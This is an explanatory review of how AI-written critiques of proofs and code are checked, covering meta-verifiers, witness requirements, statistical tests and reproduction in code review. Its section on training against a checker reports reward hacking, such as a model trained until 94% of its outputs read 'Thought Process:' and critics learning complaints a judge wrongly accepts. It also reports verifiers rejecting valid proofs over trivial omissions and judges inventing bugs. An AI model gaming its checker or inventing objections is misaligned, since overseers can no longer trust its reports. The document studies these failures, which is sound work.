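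Giving the verifier more valid proofs to learn from did help. Kong and colleagues first added more expert-labelled examples, most of them invalid, and TPR fell to 56.8. They then had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' corrections and added about 1,200 of the repaired proofs to the training data, and TPR rose to 81.4. A verifier trained mostly on invalid proofs becomes biased towards reporting flaws, and in this experiment changing the mix of proofs prevented far more wrongful rejections than grading the explanations did.

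### How many correct rejections have good reasons?

Kong and colleagues' benchmark of 888 proofs also shows how far scoring only the verdicts can overstate the quality of a critique. GPT-5.5-xhigh's score on the invalid proofs fell from 73.3 to 55.1 when the grading also counted its reasons, so it earned an average of about 0.75 credit per correct rejection.

That average could mean, at one extreme, that half of these rejections had poor reasons and earned 0.5, while the other half fully matched the experts' reasons. At the other extreme, nearly all of them earned 0.75, because the model found the main error but missed a lesser one or added a limited false claim. Either way, at least half of its correct rejections fell short of a full match.

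The same calculation for some other models shows a pattern:

| Model | Invalid proofs rejected | Score when reasons count | Average credit per correct rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 73.3% | 55.1 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49.0% | 39.1 | 0.80 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.7% | 32.0 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0 | 0.92 |

Models that reject fewer invalid proofs tend to give better reasons when they do. This resembles the trade-off in CriticGPT, where the critics that caught more bugs also made more false claims. The pattern may also arise because lenient models reject only proofs with obvious errors, which are easier to explain.

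Claude's figure is a little less certain than the others because the grading model may have misread some of Claude's critiques. For valid proofs, only the verdict matters, so the scores with and without graded reasons should be identical. They are within 0.2 points of each other for ten of the models but differ by 2.6 for Claude.

### Results against human labels

Barkallah and colleagues come closer to testing the second check on its own. Their calibrator normally decides which of the errors reported in a proof's modules count. In one experiment on 200 competition proofs, they had it accept every reported error and only work out which step of the original proof each one belonged to. The error reports were the same as in the full method, and people had labelled all 1,860 steps as right or wrong.

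Without the calibrator's judgment, the method did worse than a model that simply read the original proof, so looking for possible errors in small pieces helped only when the calibrator checked them. The calibrator also grades every step again and can report errors that the earlier stage missed. In addition, it removes errors that the rewriting introduced, which an ordinary critic wouldn't encounter. Checking reported flaws could therefore help less in other systems.

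The human labels also show only whether a step is wrong, so a critic that flags a wrong step for a false reason is still counted as correct. Barkallah and colleagues used a stricter test on their 16 research-level proofs, in which a reported error had to match the substance of a referee's objection. In a single run with GPT-5.5, their full method found more of the known errors than a direct reading did, but its precision was almost the same (0.77 versus 0.76). So even after calibration, roughly a quarter of the reported errors matched nothing the referees had found. The sample contains only 24 known errors, and GPT-5.5 also decided which reports matched them.

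Results from peer review are much less encouraging. The benchmark in *PremiseCheck* consists of 9,267 review comments on 217 papers, labeled using experts' judgments of whether each comment is factually correct. The task is very close to meta-verification because the checker receives a paper and one criticism of it and has to decide whether the criticism is true. Given a random false comment and a random true one, GPT-5.5 rated the false one more suspicious 63% to 68% of the time, depending on the field, compared with 50% for guessing.

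*PremiseCheck* proposes splitting each comment into explicit factual statements and checking them separately. This method is about as accurate as GPT-5.5 and cheaper. In reviews of language-processing papers, 4.8% of all comments are false, but among the 5% that the method rates most suspicious, the rate is two to three times as high, or about 10% to 14%. Deleting all the suspicious comments would reduce the share of false ones only to about 4.3% to 4.5%, and would remove six to nine true comments for every false one. The researchers sensibly recommend showing suspicious comments to a person instead.

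This is harder than checking many AI critiques. The papers are long, and most of the errors are unlikely to be obvious because expert reviewers made them. Some labels may also be wrong. Annotators examined some of the false comments that the method had missed and found the label questionable in 40% of them. Still, the result shows that a strong model can be bad at judging whether a specific criticism is true, even when it is given the work being criticized.

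The size of any reduction also depends on how often the original critic fabricates flaws, which varies widely. DeepSeek-V3, a general model, reported errors in all 247 correct proofs in a test from *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). In Kong and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.5-xhigh wrongly rejected about a fifth of the valid proofs, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 4%. A filter that removed most of DeepSeek-V3's false objections would produce a large drop, but it might make little difference to Claude's results.

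### Measuring the reduction properly

A sound measurement would begin with people judging individual claims. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists assess 2,960 separate criticisms from human and AI reviews of papers in *Nature* and related journals. The scientists first decided whether the issue existed in the paper and the reviewer had stated it clearly. They went on to judge whether it was significant, and then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence, only if it passed that first test. This order separates a fabricated flaw from a nitpick. AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer of each paper, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported.

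The work took 469 hours, or nine and a half minutes per criticism. At that pace, judging 200 claims from a verifier before meta-verification and 200 from after it would take about 63 hours. If 19% of the first group and 4% of the second were fabricated, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 14% to 25% and 2% to 8%, easily enough to confirm a real drop. Claims about olympiad proofs would probably take longer to judge, and several claims from one critique would provide less evidence than the same number from different critiques. But a study of this size would cost little compared with training such a model.

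The judges should also have no connection with the reward, and ideally shouldn't know which version of the verifier wrote a critique. Using a different AI model as the judge is cheaper but riskier. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that checks claims in AI-written medical answers against heart disease guidelines. An audit confirmed 284 hallucinations in the first round of answers, but it also found 113 cases in which two AI verifiers both wrongly rejected a claim. A study that used the second verifier to judge the first would have counted all 113 as real errors.

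Zubeldia and colleagues used a panel of three models from different companies to decide whether AI reviewers had found errors planted in scientific papers. All three models agreed in 93.5% of 4,084 decisions. But models can agree on the same mistake, so people would still need to check a sample of the unanimous decisions.

Finally, a study has to count the real flaws that remain. Suppose a verifier starts with 100 claims, and two different filters both reduce the share of fabricated flaws to 4%:

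| | Real flaws reported | Fabricated flaws reported | Fabricated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 81 | 19 | 19% |
| Filter A | 72 | 3 | 4% |
| Filter B | 24 | 1 | 4% |

Filter A dismisses 9 real flaws and filter B dismisses 57, but they would look equally good in a paper that reported only the last column. Zubeldia and colleagues ran the same reviewers on papers with planted errors and on unaltered copies, a design that can distinguish the two filters. Running a critic on both kinds of papers, with and without the second check, would show how many false objections the check removes and how many known errors it throws out.

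## Which errors still get through?

Even if the second check removed every fabricated flaw, the critique could still omit the worst problem in the proof. The check can also make mistakes, and a critic trained against it may learn to exploit them.

### Flaws that the critic never reported

A filter such as the one in *CAPE* can remove flaws from a verifier's list but can't add any that the verifier missed. Shao and colleagues explicitly gave their meta-verifier the same limit. If a critique finds no errors, the meta-verifier has to treat the critique's analysis as reasonable, "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. A critique that approved all three steps of the odd-integers proof and scored it 1 would therefore get full marks.

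The rule keeps the meta-verifier's task small. To find missed flaws, the meta-verifier would have to read the whole proof as critically as the verifier did, losing the advantage of examining one named claim at a time. *ScalePRM* gives up that advantage by prompting the checking model to recheck every step, including those the verifier marked correct, and look for errors the verifier missed. This is closer to a second verifier than to a check on reported flaws.

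In training, the experts' scores make up for the rule. A verifier that gives 1 to a proof the experts scored 0 gets no reward, however the meta-verifier rates its critique. In use there is no expert score, and the main protection is to ask for more critiques, which works only if some of them report the flaw. If each critique independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, at least one of 64 critiques would do so 47% of the time. If the verifier never recognised that kind of flaw, asking for more critiques would not help.

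Current models still miss many errors. GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted 112 of the invalid proofs in Kong and colleagues' benchmark, about a quarter of the total, and 99 of these had errors in their reasoning or structure. The most common error, in 51 proofs, was an unjustified leap, where the proof asserts a step that needs an argument, often with a word such as "clearly". Another 15 contained a calculation error, and 14 left out a necessary case or derivation, which is easy to overlook because every sentence on the page may be true.

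The benchmark counts a proof as invalid if it has any marked error, even one that a small correction would fix. Eleven of the 112 proofs cited the wrong earlier step, but their mathematics was otherwise right. Kong and colleagues don't say how many of the accepted proofs had a fatal error.

Some of the harder errors are easier to see when each part of a proof states what it relies on. Barkallah and colleagues describe an attempted solution to an olympiad problem in which one lemma shows that a set *S* can't contain both a number *d* and its negative. A later lemma treats this as proof that all nonzero members of *S* have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. Because each part listed its premises, the model checking the later lemma detected the change. Their method also found more errors than a direct reading did in a set of 100 research papers with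 109 known errors.

### Real flaws that the check throws out

In DeepSeek's automatic labelling, a flawed proof can enter the training data labelled as correct if the meta-verifier wrongly rejects the only accurate critique. The next verifier then gets no score reward for giving that proof a 0, even if it describes the flaw perfectly. Training on many such examples would teach it to ignore that kind of flaw.

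How often this happens depends on whether the meta-verifier's errors are random. Suppose each of 64 independent critiques has a 2% chance of reporting a very subtle flaw. About 27% of proofs with that flaw would have no critique that mentions it, so they would be labeled 1 even with a perfect meta-verifier. The five-check vote described earlier, which keeps 94% of real flaws, would raise this only to 30%. But if the meta-verifier always mistakes the flaw for a harmless shortcut, every proof with that flaw would be labeled 1, however many critiques report it.

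*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) includes a case in which an AI judge wrongly dismissed a real flaw. In the study, one model proposed a solution, a second criticised or endorsed it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In one programming task, the proposed program printed 4 instead of 1 for the input 0, and the critic pointed out that it failed on this input. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, replied with a table in which the program treated 0 as a special case and printed 1. The program had no such special case, but the judge accepted the program as correct with a stated confidence of 0.99.

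The critic also made a small mistake when it claimed that the program would print 0 instead of 4. Under DeepSeek's rules, a strict meta-verifier could have rejected this claim too, because the analysis was inaccurate. If the meta-verifier graded the flaw's existence separately from the analysis, it could keep a real flaw that the critic had described slightly wrongly.

Another safeguard is to require evidence for a dismissal. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) uses a model to check reviewers' criticisms against the papers they concern. To reject a criticism, the model must quote a passage of at least eight words, and a program confirms that the passage is in the paper. To call a criticism valid, the model must list at least three terms it searched for. A similar rule would have stopped the judge in the programming task from relying on a line of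 code that didn't exist.

The rule works best for complaints that something is missing, such as a definition. It is less useful for complaints that one step doesn't follow from another, because the missing argument may be obvious to a mathematician without appearing in the text. The checker also has to read the same version the critic read. In the peer-review study, it read the final papers, where the authors could already have fixed a problem the reviewer correctly reported. The same mismatch could occur in a system that revises a proof after each critique.

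### Objections that are true but trivial

Over-strictness caused nearly all of GPT-5.5-xhigh's wrongful rejections in Kong and colleagues' benchmark, and checking only whether a reported flaw exists can't prevent them. In their example, a verifier rejects a valid argument about stability for using a standard approximation without repeating the routine derivation. The derivation really is missing, so such a check would confirm the flaw.

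Shao and colleagues' meta-verifier also checks the score, but this only partly solves the problem, because their grading rules give 0.5 to a proof with "some details omitted". A critique that reports the missing derivation and scores the proof 0.5 could therefore pass the whole check. If enough critiques did this, the automatic procedure would label a valid proof 0.5. That may be tolerable when training a model to write proofs, since the model can learn to include more detail, but it is a serious fault when grading finished work.

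The prompt probably contributes to the rejection of valid proofs, because Kong and colleagues tell verifiers to judge "conservatively" when a step is plausible but under-justified. But models react very differently to the same prompt. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a weaker model, rejected only 17 valid proofs, though it accepted 251 invalid ones. The difficulty of the mathematics also matters for some models. On 91 proofs of doctoral-level problems, GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted 53% of the valid ones, compared with 79% on the whole benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs both on these problems and on the whole benchmark.

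Stronger models may not fix this by themselves. Across the eleven models tested on the doctoral-level problems, those that wrote better proofs were usually also better at rejecting invalid ones (a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 means the two rankings are identical). But they tended to accept fewer valid proofs (−0.49), although with so few models this second correlation could be chance.

One remedy is to ask what would follow if the complaint were right. In the odd-integers proof, reusing *k* leaves 3 + 7 uncovered, so the conclusion no longer follows for all odd integers, but failing to define "even" doesn't affect the argument. Elasky and colleagues similarly suggest that critics in debates should state which premise would change the verdict. Some cases will still be unclear. Kong and colleagues' annotators had to set proofs aside for discussion when they couldn't decide whether an apparent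 error was fatal, recoverable or not an error.

### When the checker repeats someone else's mistake

The critique influences how a meta-verifier reads the proof, because it has already described the relevant step and said what is wrong with it. The debate study shows how a model can rely on such material instead of doing its own checking. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out a rule from examples of coloured grids. They compared debates with "consultancy", in which the judge sees the proposer's case but no critique.

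Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. To find out why, the researchers had Claude Opus review the judges' written reasoning. The table shows how often a judge that reached a correct verdict had done some checking of its own, such as tracing the code:

| Judge | Without a critic | With a critic | Did the critic help? |
|---|---|---|---|
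| Qwen3.5-35B, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 | 78–100% | 91–100% | Yes |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67–82% | 16–31% | No |
| Qwen3-4B | 61–67% | 25–53% | No |

The two judges that gained nothing often summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Their critics were also no better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so the lack of testing may not fully explain why the judges didn't improve.

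On the grid puzzles, 89% to 100% of judges' wrong acceptances happened because the judge had adopted the proposer's way of looking at the problem. In one puzzle, a proposer claimed that the bottom-right quarter of the output was a copy of the input. The judge confirmed that the answer fitted this description but never tested the description against the training examples, one of which contradicted it. The answer had 165 wrong cells. Critics that endorsed wrong answers usually made the same kind of mistake.

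Critics also invented objections to correct solutions, in 0.8% to 1.7% of puzzle debates and 3.0% to 10.7% of programming debates. Elasky and colleagues think false objections to code are easier to make plausible because a reader who doesn't run the program can't easily spot a bad trace. In one case, a critic traced a program by hand but left out a line that reduced a counter, then repeated the same trace after the proposer pointed out the omission. In another, the proposer and critic both correctly endorsed a program, but the judge overruled them by inventing a bug that a line of the code prevented.

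Meta-verifiers may make these mistakes too, but this is an inference from judges that assessed solutions, not critiques. When those judges adopted a framing, it was usually the proposer's. DeepSeek trained its meta-verifier for the job and told it to compare the critique's description with the proof, which should help. The rates in the debate study are also uncertain because no person checked Claude's reviews of the reasoning.

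In the three pairs where debate succeeded, the judges ended up within three percentage points of the critics' own scores. That is a good result for a weak judge learning from a stronger critic, but a meta-verifier has to correct the critic's mistakes, which it can't do by agreeing with the critic.

The risk of shared mistakes is probably greatest when one model does every job. In their most intensive searches for olympiad solutions, Shao and colleagues used one model to both write and verify the proofs. A model that accepts a false lemma may use it in a proof and then approve that step. *Theorist Toolbox* acknowledges that a flawed lemma accepted by both its proposer and its verifier would go undetected.

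Using a different model for the check should help, but there is little direct evidence. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions together found 42.7% of the errors, while a review by Claude combined with one by another company's model found 56.7%. Of all the errors that Claude or GPT-5.4 found, about 41% were found by both.

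However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from a better reviewer rather than the difference between models. A small, cheap model from another company did no better than Claude. Song tested whether reviewers could find errors, not whether they could judge someone else's claims about them.

### When the critic learns what the checker accepts

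Training adds a risk that ordinary use doesn't have, because it reinforces whatever the meta-verifier approves, including what it approves by mistake. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of mistaken rewards in reinforcement learning and concluded that the pattern of the mistakes matters more than how often they occur.

Random mistakes mostly slow learning down. Suppose a checker gives a reward of 1 to work it approves and 0 to work it rejects. Good work then earns the TPR on average, and bad work earns the share of bad work that the checker wrongly approves, which the survey calls the FPR and which equals 1 − TNR. The difference between the two is what the model has to learn from:

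$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = \text{TPR} - (1 - \text{TNR})$$

*J* is the share of sound critiques a meta-verifier approves minus the share of unsound ones it approves, so a perfect meta-verifier has a *J* of 1. If it approves 80% of sound critiques and 30% of unsound ones, *J* is 0.5, and the average advantage of writing a sound critique is half what it would be with a perfect one. At 0 the reward doesn't distinguish sound critiques from unsound ones, and below 0 it favours unsound ones. In GRPO, *J* scales the learning signal exactly if the algorithm only subtracts the group's average reward. The common version also divides by the spread of the rewards, which further changes the size of the signal.

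Some models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In one study in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which reduces *J* to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, so *J* alone doesn't predict the outcome.

Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because a model can learn to cause them. In a controlled experiment, a model's accuracy fell to 0.6% when it was trained with a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. Similar failures have occurred when no flaw was deliberately planted. One AI judge tended to approve answers that began like reasoning, and after a model was trained against it, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

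An average error rate can hide a kind of error that a checker always misses. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four programs that compare a model's answer with the correct one. One accepted 16% of the answers that were off by one. Because it allowed an error of 0.01%, it rejected every such answer when the correct number was below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 upwards. A meta-verifier that is right about most objections could likewise always accept one kind, such as complaints about skipped cases, even when they are wrong.

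Shao and colleagues also reward the verifier for matching the experts' score, so it could exploit such a weakness mainly on flawed proofs, where it could give the right score and justify it with whatever complaint the meta-verifier tends to accept. Kong and colleagues make this harder by giving the grading model an expert's description of the real errors. Neither team reports testing for learned tricks, and the research that Gupta and Joshi reviewed is mainly about rewards for answers and programs, so it is unknown how readily a critic would learn such tricks.

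Testing the checker before training isn't enough, because its accuracy can change as the work it judges changes. In one study, a verifier rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. In another study, retraining judges on known tricks prevented the collapses the researchers had seen, but a new search found tricks that still fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

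Even regular access to correct rewards may not be enough. In the controlled experiment, using a perfect checker on every tenth training step only turned some permanent stalls into delays. Preventing a collapse took a perfect checker on every second step, far more often than people could review critiques, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

### Who checks the meta-verifier?

A model added to check the meta-verifier would itself need checking. It might also add little if it could see the earlier verdicts. Song describes a small pilot from an earlier study in which the later stages of a review pipeline could read the earlier conclusions and only confirmed them. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* cautions that agreement between auditors doesn't show that they are right. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey estimated that nine leading AI judges, whose mistakes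 were correlated, were worth about two independent votes.

In DeepSeek's system, people make the final check in some places but not in others. Experts graded the critiques that trained the meta-verifier, compared some automatic labels with their own judgments, and assessed the final proofs for the olympiad problems. But in a test on 91 other problems, Shao and colleagues used their own verifier to grade proofs from their model, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only their model had trained on rewards from this line of verifiers, so the comparison may favour it.

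People can estimate the error rate without checking every label. If experts examine 300 randomly chosen labels and find no mistakes, the overall error rate is probably below 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The experts need to judge each proof before they see its automatic label, or they may adopt the label's mistakes.

A random sample can easily miss dismissed flaws because they are concentrated among proofs that were labelled 1 even though at least one critique reported a flaw. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 labelled proofs belong to this group and that 25 of those 500 contain a real flaw. A random sample of 300 from all 10,000 would include fewer than one of the 25 on average, while a random sample of 300 from the group would include 15. A random sample of all the proofs is still needed to find missed flaws, because no critique mentioned them.

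Rare tricks are hard to catch early. If a verifier used a misleading complaint in one critique in a thousand, a sample of 300 critiques would contain no example 74% of the time. Training could then make the complaint common within a few hundred steps. In one of the surveyed experiments, researchers planted eight weaknesses in a judge. Models learned to exploit six of them after between 68 and 478 steps, and never found the other two. Experts therefore need to take new samples during training as well as before and after it.

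Experts can be wrong too. Huang and colleagues found errors in proofs that humans had approved. When an expert and a meta-verifier disagree about a claimed flaw, a second expert should check the proof before anyone counts the disagreement as the model's mistake.

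## Can a claimed flaw be tested instead of judged?

The checks described so far, except for the program that scores bounding boxes by their overlap, depend on a person or a model judging whether a claim is true. Another approach is to require the critic to supply evidence that someone can check separately, such as an input that crashes a program. A critic that invents a flaw then has to invent evidence for it too, which is often easier to expose than a false opinion.

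### Critiques that carry a witness

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires such evidence when comparing models on questions too hard for people to grade. The paper uses the term "witness" for proof of an error that a verifier can check by reading only a small part of the answer. It could be a counterexample, a failing test, a mistake in one line of algebra, or two statements that contradict each other.

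In the odd-integers proof, 3 and 7 are a witness against step 1, because 3 = 2*k* + 1 requires *k* to be 1 and 7 = 2*k* + 1 requires it to be 3. A witness for the factoring complaint would be a value of *k* for which 4*k* + 2 and 2(2*k* + 1) differ. No such value exists, so any value the critic names will fail when substituted. Requiring a witness makes the critic prove its complaint, whereas DeepSeek's meta-verifier may have to find an argument that refutes it.

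Formally, a critique is a claim *c* together with a witness *w*, aimed at an answer *a* to a question *q*. A verifier *V*, which here means whoever checks the witness, has a fixed budget *B* of time or effort and returns one of three results:

$$\text{Check}_V(w;\, q, a, B) \in \{\text{upheld},\ \text{rejected},\ \text{unresolved}\}$$

A critique is valid only if the result is "upheld". The definition also requires the verifier to be sound, meaning that it never upholds an invalid witness. There are three types of claim:

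- An **incorrectness** claim identifies a specific error in the answer.
- An **ill-posedness** claim says that the question itself is defective. The witness might be two reasonable readings that lead to different answers.
- An **obscurity** claim says that nobody can check the answer within the budget, because a step is missing or a symbol has no definition. The witness is the gap.

An answer is "critique-resilient" if no critic produces a valid incorrectness or obscurity claim against it. Such an answer may still be wrong, because a better critic or a larger budget might reveal an error. A correct proof can also fail this test if it has a large gap, because a critic can validly claim that it is obscure.

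### What happened when eight models criticised one another

Marro and colleagues tested the method on mathematics with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote and answered one question in each of 44 fields, which made 352 questions. The other seven models then tried each question, which made 2,464 attempts. If another model showed that a question was ill-posed or that its author's answer was wrong, the researchers dropped the question. That left 1,897 attempts, 78 of which produced no answer.

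The models then reviewed the answers to the questions they had written, accepting 1,201 and criticising 618. The critic and the model that answered could debate each critique for up to five turns a side, after which the other six models voted. A unanimous vote was final, and people with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decided the rest.

The published totals imply that about 593 of the 618 critiques succeeded and 25 failed, a failure rate of 4%. This isn't the rate of fabricated flaws, because the 25 failures include nitpicks and critiques that misdiagnosed an answer that was in fact wrong. The 593 successes also include critiques that mixed a real error with a false claim, since one real material error was enough to succeed. Critics had checked and revised their critiques before submitting them, so the totals cover only the revised versions. Every critic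 worked under the witness requirement, so the experiment can't show how many fabrications it prevented.

In this experiment, the verifiers read the witnesses but did not have to run anything, so the check still relied on their judgment, though on a narrower question than whether the whole answer was right. Unanimous panels of models decided all but about 44 of the critiques.

In one published case, a critic pointed out that an answer had used the name "trace norm" for a different quantity, and the model that wrote the answer conceded the mistake. Five judges upheld the critique, but GPT-3.5 wrongly voted against it, although its own explanation said that the concession showed the critique was valid. Because the vote was not unanimous, the case went to a person.

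Even so, Marro and colleagues argue that weak models can judge critiques reliably. With GPT-5.4 as the reference, GPT-3.5 answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly but agreed with GPT-5.4 on 95.3% of critiques. The rankings of the eight models also hardly changed when any one of them replaced the human judges.

Neither result is strong evidence of careful checking. A judge that upheld every critique would have matched about 96% of the final decisions. It would also have changed only about 25 of the 1,897 results, too few to alter the rankings much. A better test would include many more false critiques.

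The researchers also looked for missed flaws by comparing answers that had survived criticism. GPT-5.4 judged 4.2% of 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question to be incompatible, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs that included GPT-3.5, but at most 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest models. This method can't detect mistakes that both models make, because their answers would agree.

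People spent about 90 hours judging the claims. If that time covered all 186 claims they saw, including those from preliminary experiments, each took about half an hour on average. A witness narrows a claim, but checking it can still require expertise and time.

### Turning a criticism into a statistical test

A calculation can sometimes replace the judge in checking whether a claimed flaw is real. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) does this for criticisms of statistical models, which are sets of assumptions about how data arise. A statistical model can generate artificial datasets, which should resemble the real data if the model is good.

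In CriticAL, GPT-4 Turbo reads a description of the data and the model's code, then writes short Python functions. Each function computes one number that might expose a weakness, such as the difference in the spread of readings between basements and first floors. The system computes that number, *T*, for the real data *Y* and for *m* datasets simulated from the model, then counts how often the simulated value is at least as large as the real one:

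$$p = \frac{\text{number of simulated datasets with } T(Y_i^{\text{sim}}) \ge T(Y)}{m}$$

A small *p* means the model rarely produces a value as high as the real one. CriticAL reports a discrepancy only if the corrected *p* is at or below a significance threshold α.

A critic that tries many tests will eventually get a striking result by luck. With 24 independent tests and a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm about a correct model is 71%. CriticAL therefore uses the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each *p* by the number of tests. If 3 of 1,000 simulated datasets match or exceed the real value, *p* is 0.003, but the corrected figure is 0.072, which is above the threshold, so CriticAL discards the criticism. If only 1 does, the corrected figure is 0.024 and CriticAL keeps the criticism. The correction holds the overall chance of a false alarm to about 5% at most,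 but it also discards some real but small discrepancies.

Li and colleagues measured false alarms by pairing models with artificial data. In some pairs the model matched the process that produced the data, and in others it had a known defect. With 24 proposed tests per run, the share of sound models that CriticAL wrongly flagged closely followed the threshold. At any given false-alarm rate, CriticAL also caught more of the defective models than standard tests of the mean and the variance did.

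Those two tests are an easy baseline to beat, because a model can get the mean and variance right and still miss extreme values. One defective model assumed a bell curve for data that had more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, and CriticAL proposed a test of those extremes.

Li and colleagues didn't measure these rates for a naive critic, an LLM simply asked to find discrepancies. They compared it with CriticAL in a smaller case study about radioactive radon gas in houses. They generated radon levels from the floor of the house and the local uranium level, added two irrelevant columns, "county" and "soil", and gave both critics a model that left out the floor.

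Each critic produced twenty critiques. CriticAL kept five after testing, and in four of those it correctly noted that radon varied by floor. The naive critic recommended general expansions of the model, and another LLM following its advice often added every available column, including irrelevant ones. This example illustrates the problem but doesn't give an error rate for naive critics.

CriticAL's fifth critique was right that the model failed to capture the range of radon levels, but it didn't identify the missing floor variable as the cause. The LLM that revised the model then added columns indiscriminately. A statistical test can confirm that a discrepancy exists, but it does not check the LLM's explanation of that discrepancy.

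### A crash and a design flaw

In code, the most direct evidence is a test that anyone can run. Suppose an online shop uses this (invented) function in its daily sales report:

```python
def average_order(orders):
    return sum(orders) / len(orders)
```

An AI reviewer complains that the function crashes on a day with no orders, and that calculations like this one belong in a shared module because other reports will need them.

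The meta-verifier tests the reported crash by running `average_order([])`. Python stops with the error "division by zero" every time. Anyone can repeat the test, and the result doesn't depend on which model wrote the complaint or how persuasive it was. After a repair, the same test shows whether the crash is gone.

No test can settle the complaint about the design, because the function gives the same results wherever it is stored. Whether the complaint is right depends on which reports the shop will need next year and how much its programmers dislike duplicated code. Getting a second model's verdict, or a vote from five, only adds opinions. The complaint may still be the more valuable of the two, since a shop that copies the function into ten reports will have to fix the crash ten times.

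Many security complaints can be tested the same way as the crash. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) describes a program that let one user read another's files by putting encoded slashes in a file path. A test could log in as one user, request a second user's file with such a path, and check whether the program returns it. A returned file would establish more than a crash, because a crash alone doesn't show that an attacker could gain anything from it.

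Tests can also cover more than the one input a critic names. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends property tests, which state a rule that must always hold and generate thousands of inputs that might break it. For the file-path bug, the rule would be that no request returns another user's file. Osmani also recommends differential tests, which run the old and new versions of a program on the same inputs and compare the results. If a critic claims that a rewrite changed a program's behaviour, a difference on one input confirms the change, which is a flaw unless it was intended.

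### How companies confirm reported bugs

AI code reviewers usually examine a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a program. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) describes a team of agents that search for bugs in parallel, verify them to remove false ones, and rank the rest by severity. The company's documentation, *Code Review*, says the verification step checks possible bugs "against actual code behavior", which could mean running the code or only reading it closely.

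In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) describes how the team at Anthropic uses agents to look for bugs and verifiers to vote on each finding. Only findings that pass the vote go forward. A separate security review follows, and an unresolved finding from either review blocks the change. Claude runs the program's tests before these reviews, but a program can pass its existing tests and still contain the reported bug. Unless the verifiers run something that triggers the bug, they are judging the finding rather than testing it.

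Those opinions also come from one family of models. paddo points out that five copies of Claude share any blind spot Claude has. In paddo's tests, Claude Opus failed the same two checks in all four attempts at one change, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time.

Anthropic says that a separate cloud service, ultrareview, reports only findings that have been "independently reproduced and verified". This is the clearest commitment to reproducing failures in any of these descriptions, but Anthropic doesn't explain what counts as reproducing a finding or what happens to a real bug that the service can't reproduce.

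In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's code reviewer. It can read the whole repository and run code, unlike the older CriticGPT, which they call unsuitable for practical deployment. Giving GPT-5 these two abilities helped it catch more critical bugs and raise fewer false alarms. They report the combined effect, so it isn't clear how much came from running code and how much from reading more of it. They also don't say that the reviewer must reproduce a bug before reporting it.

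The published figures measure different things:

| Reviewer | Check on each finding | Published figure | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Code Review | Agents verify it | Under 1% marked incorrect | Anthropic's engineers |
| Anthropic's ultrareview | Reproduction in the cloud | No error rate | – |
| OpenAI's reviewer | Reviewer can run code | 52.7% of comments led to a code change | Programmers who received the comments |
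| paddo's second reviewer | Claude compares it with the code | About 25% wrong | Claude |

Anthropic's figure is the lowest, but it counts only the findings that engineers marked as incorrect. Busy engineers may ignore a false finding without marking it. If they marked only one in ten false findings, a published rate of 1% would mean that 10% of findings were wrong. The engineers were also judging their own company's product, and it is unclear whether they reproduced the bugs they accepted.

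OpenAI's 52.7% isn't an error rate either, because a programmer may ignore a correct comment when the problem is too small to fix, or change the code in response to a mistaken one. For code written entirely by OpenAI's Codex, 46% of comments led to a change, compared with 53% for code written by people. That difference could reflect the quality of the comments or how much the programmers cared about each kind of code.

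paddo's 25% describes findings before the check, whereas Anthropic's figure describes what remained after it, so the two don't show that one reviewer is 25 times as accurate as the other. In paddo's setup, Claude reviews a change, then Codex, Grok or Gemini reviews it, and Claude decides which of the new findings are real. On 51 occasions when another model reviewed a change that Claude had already reviewed, it found at least one bug that Claude then accepted in 45.

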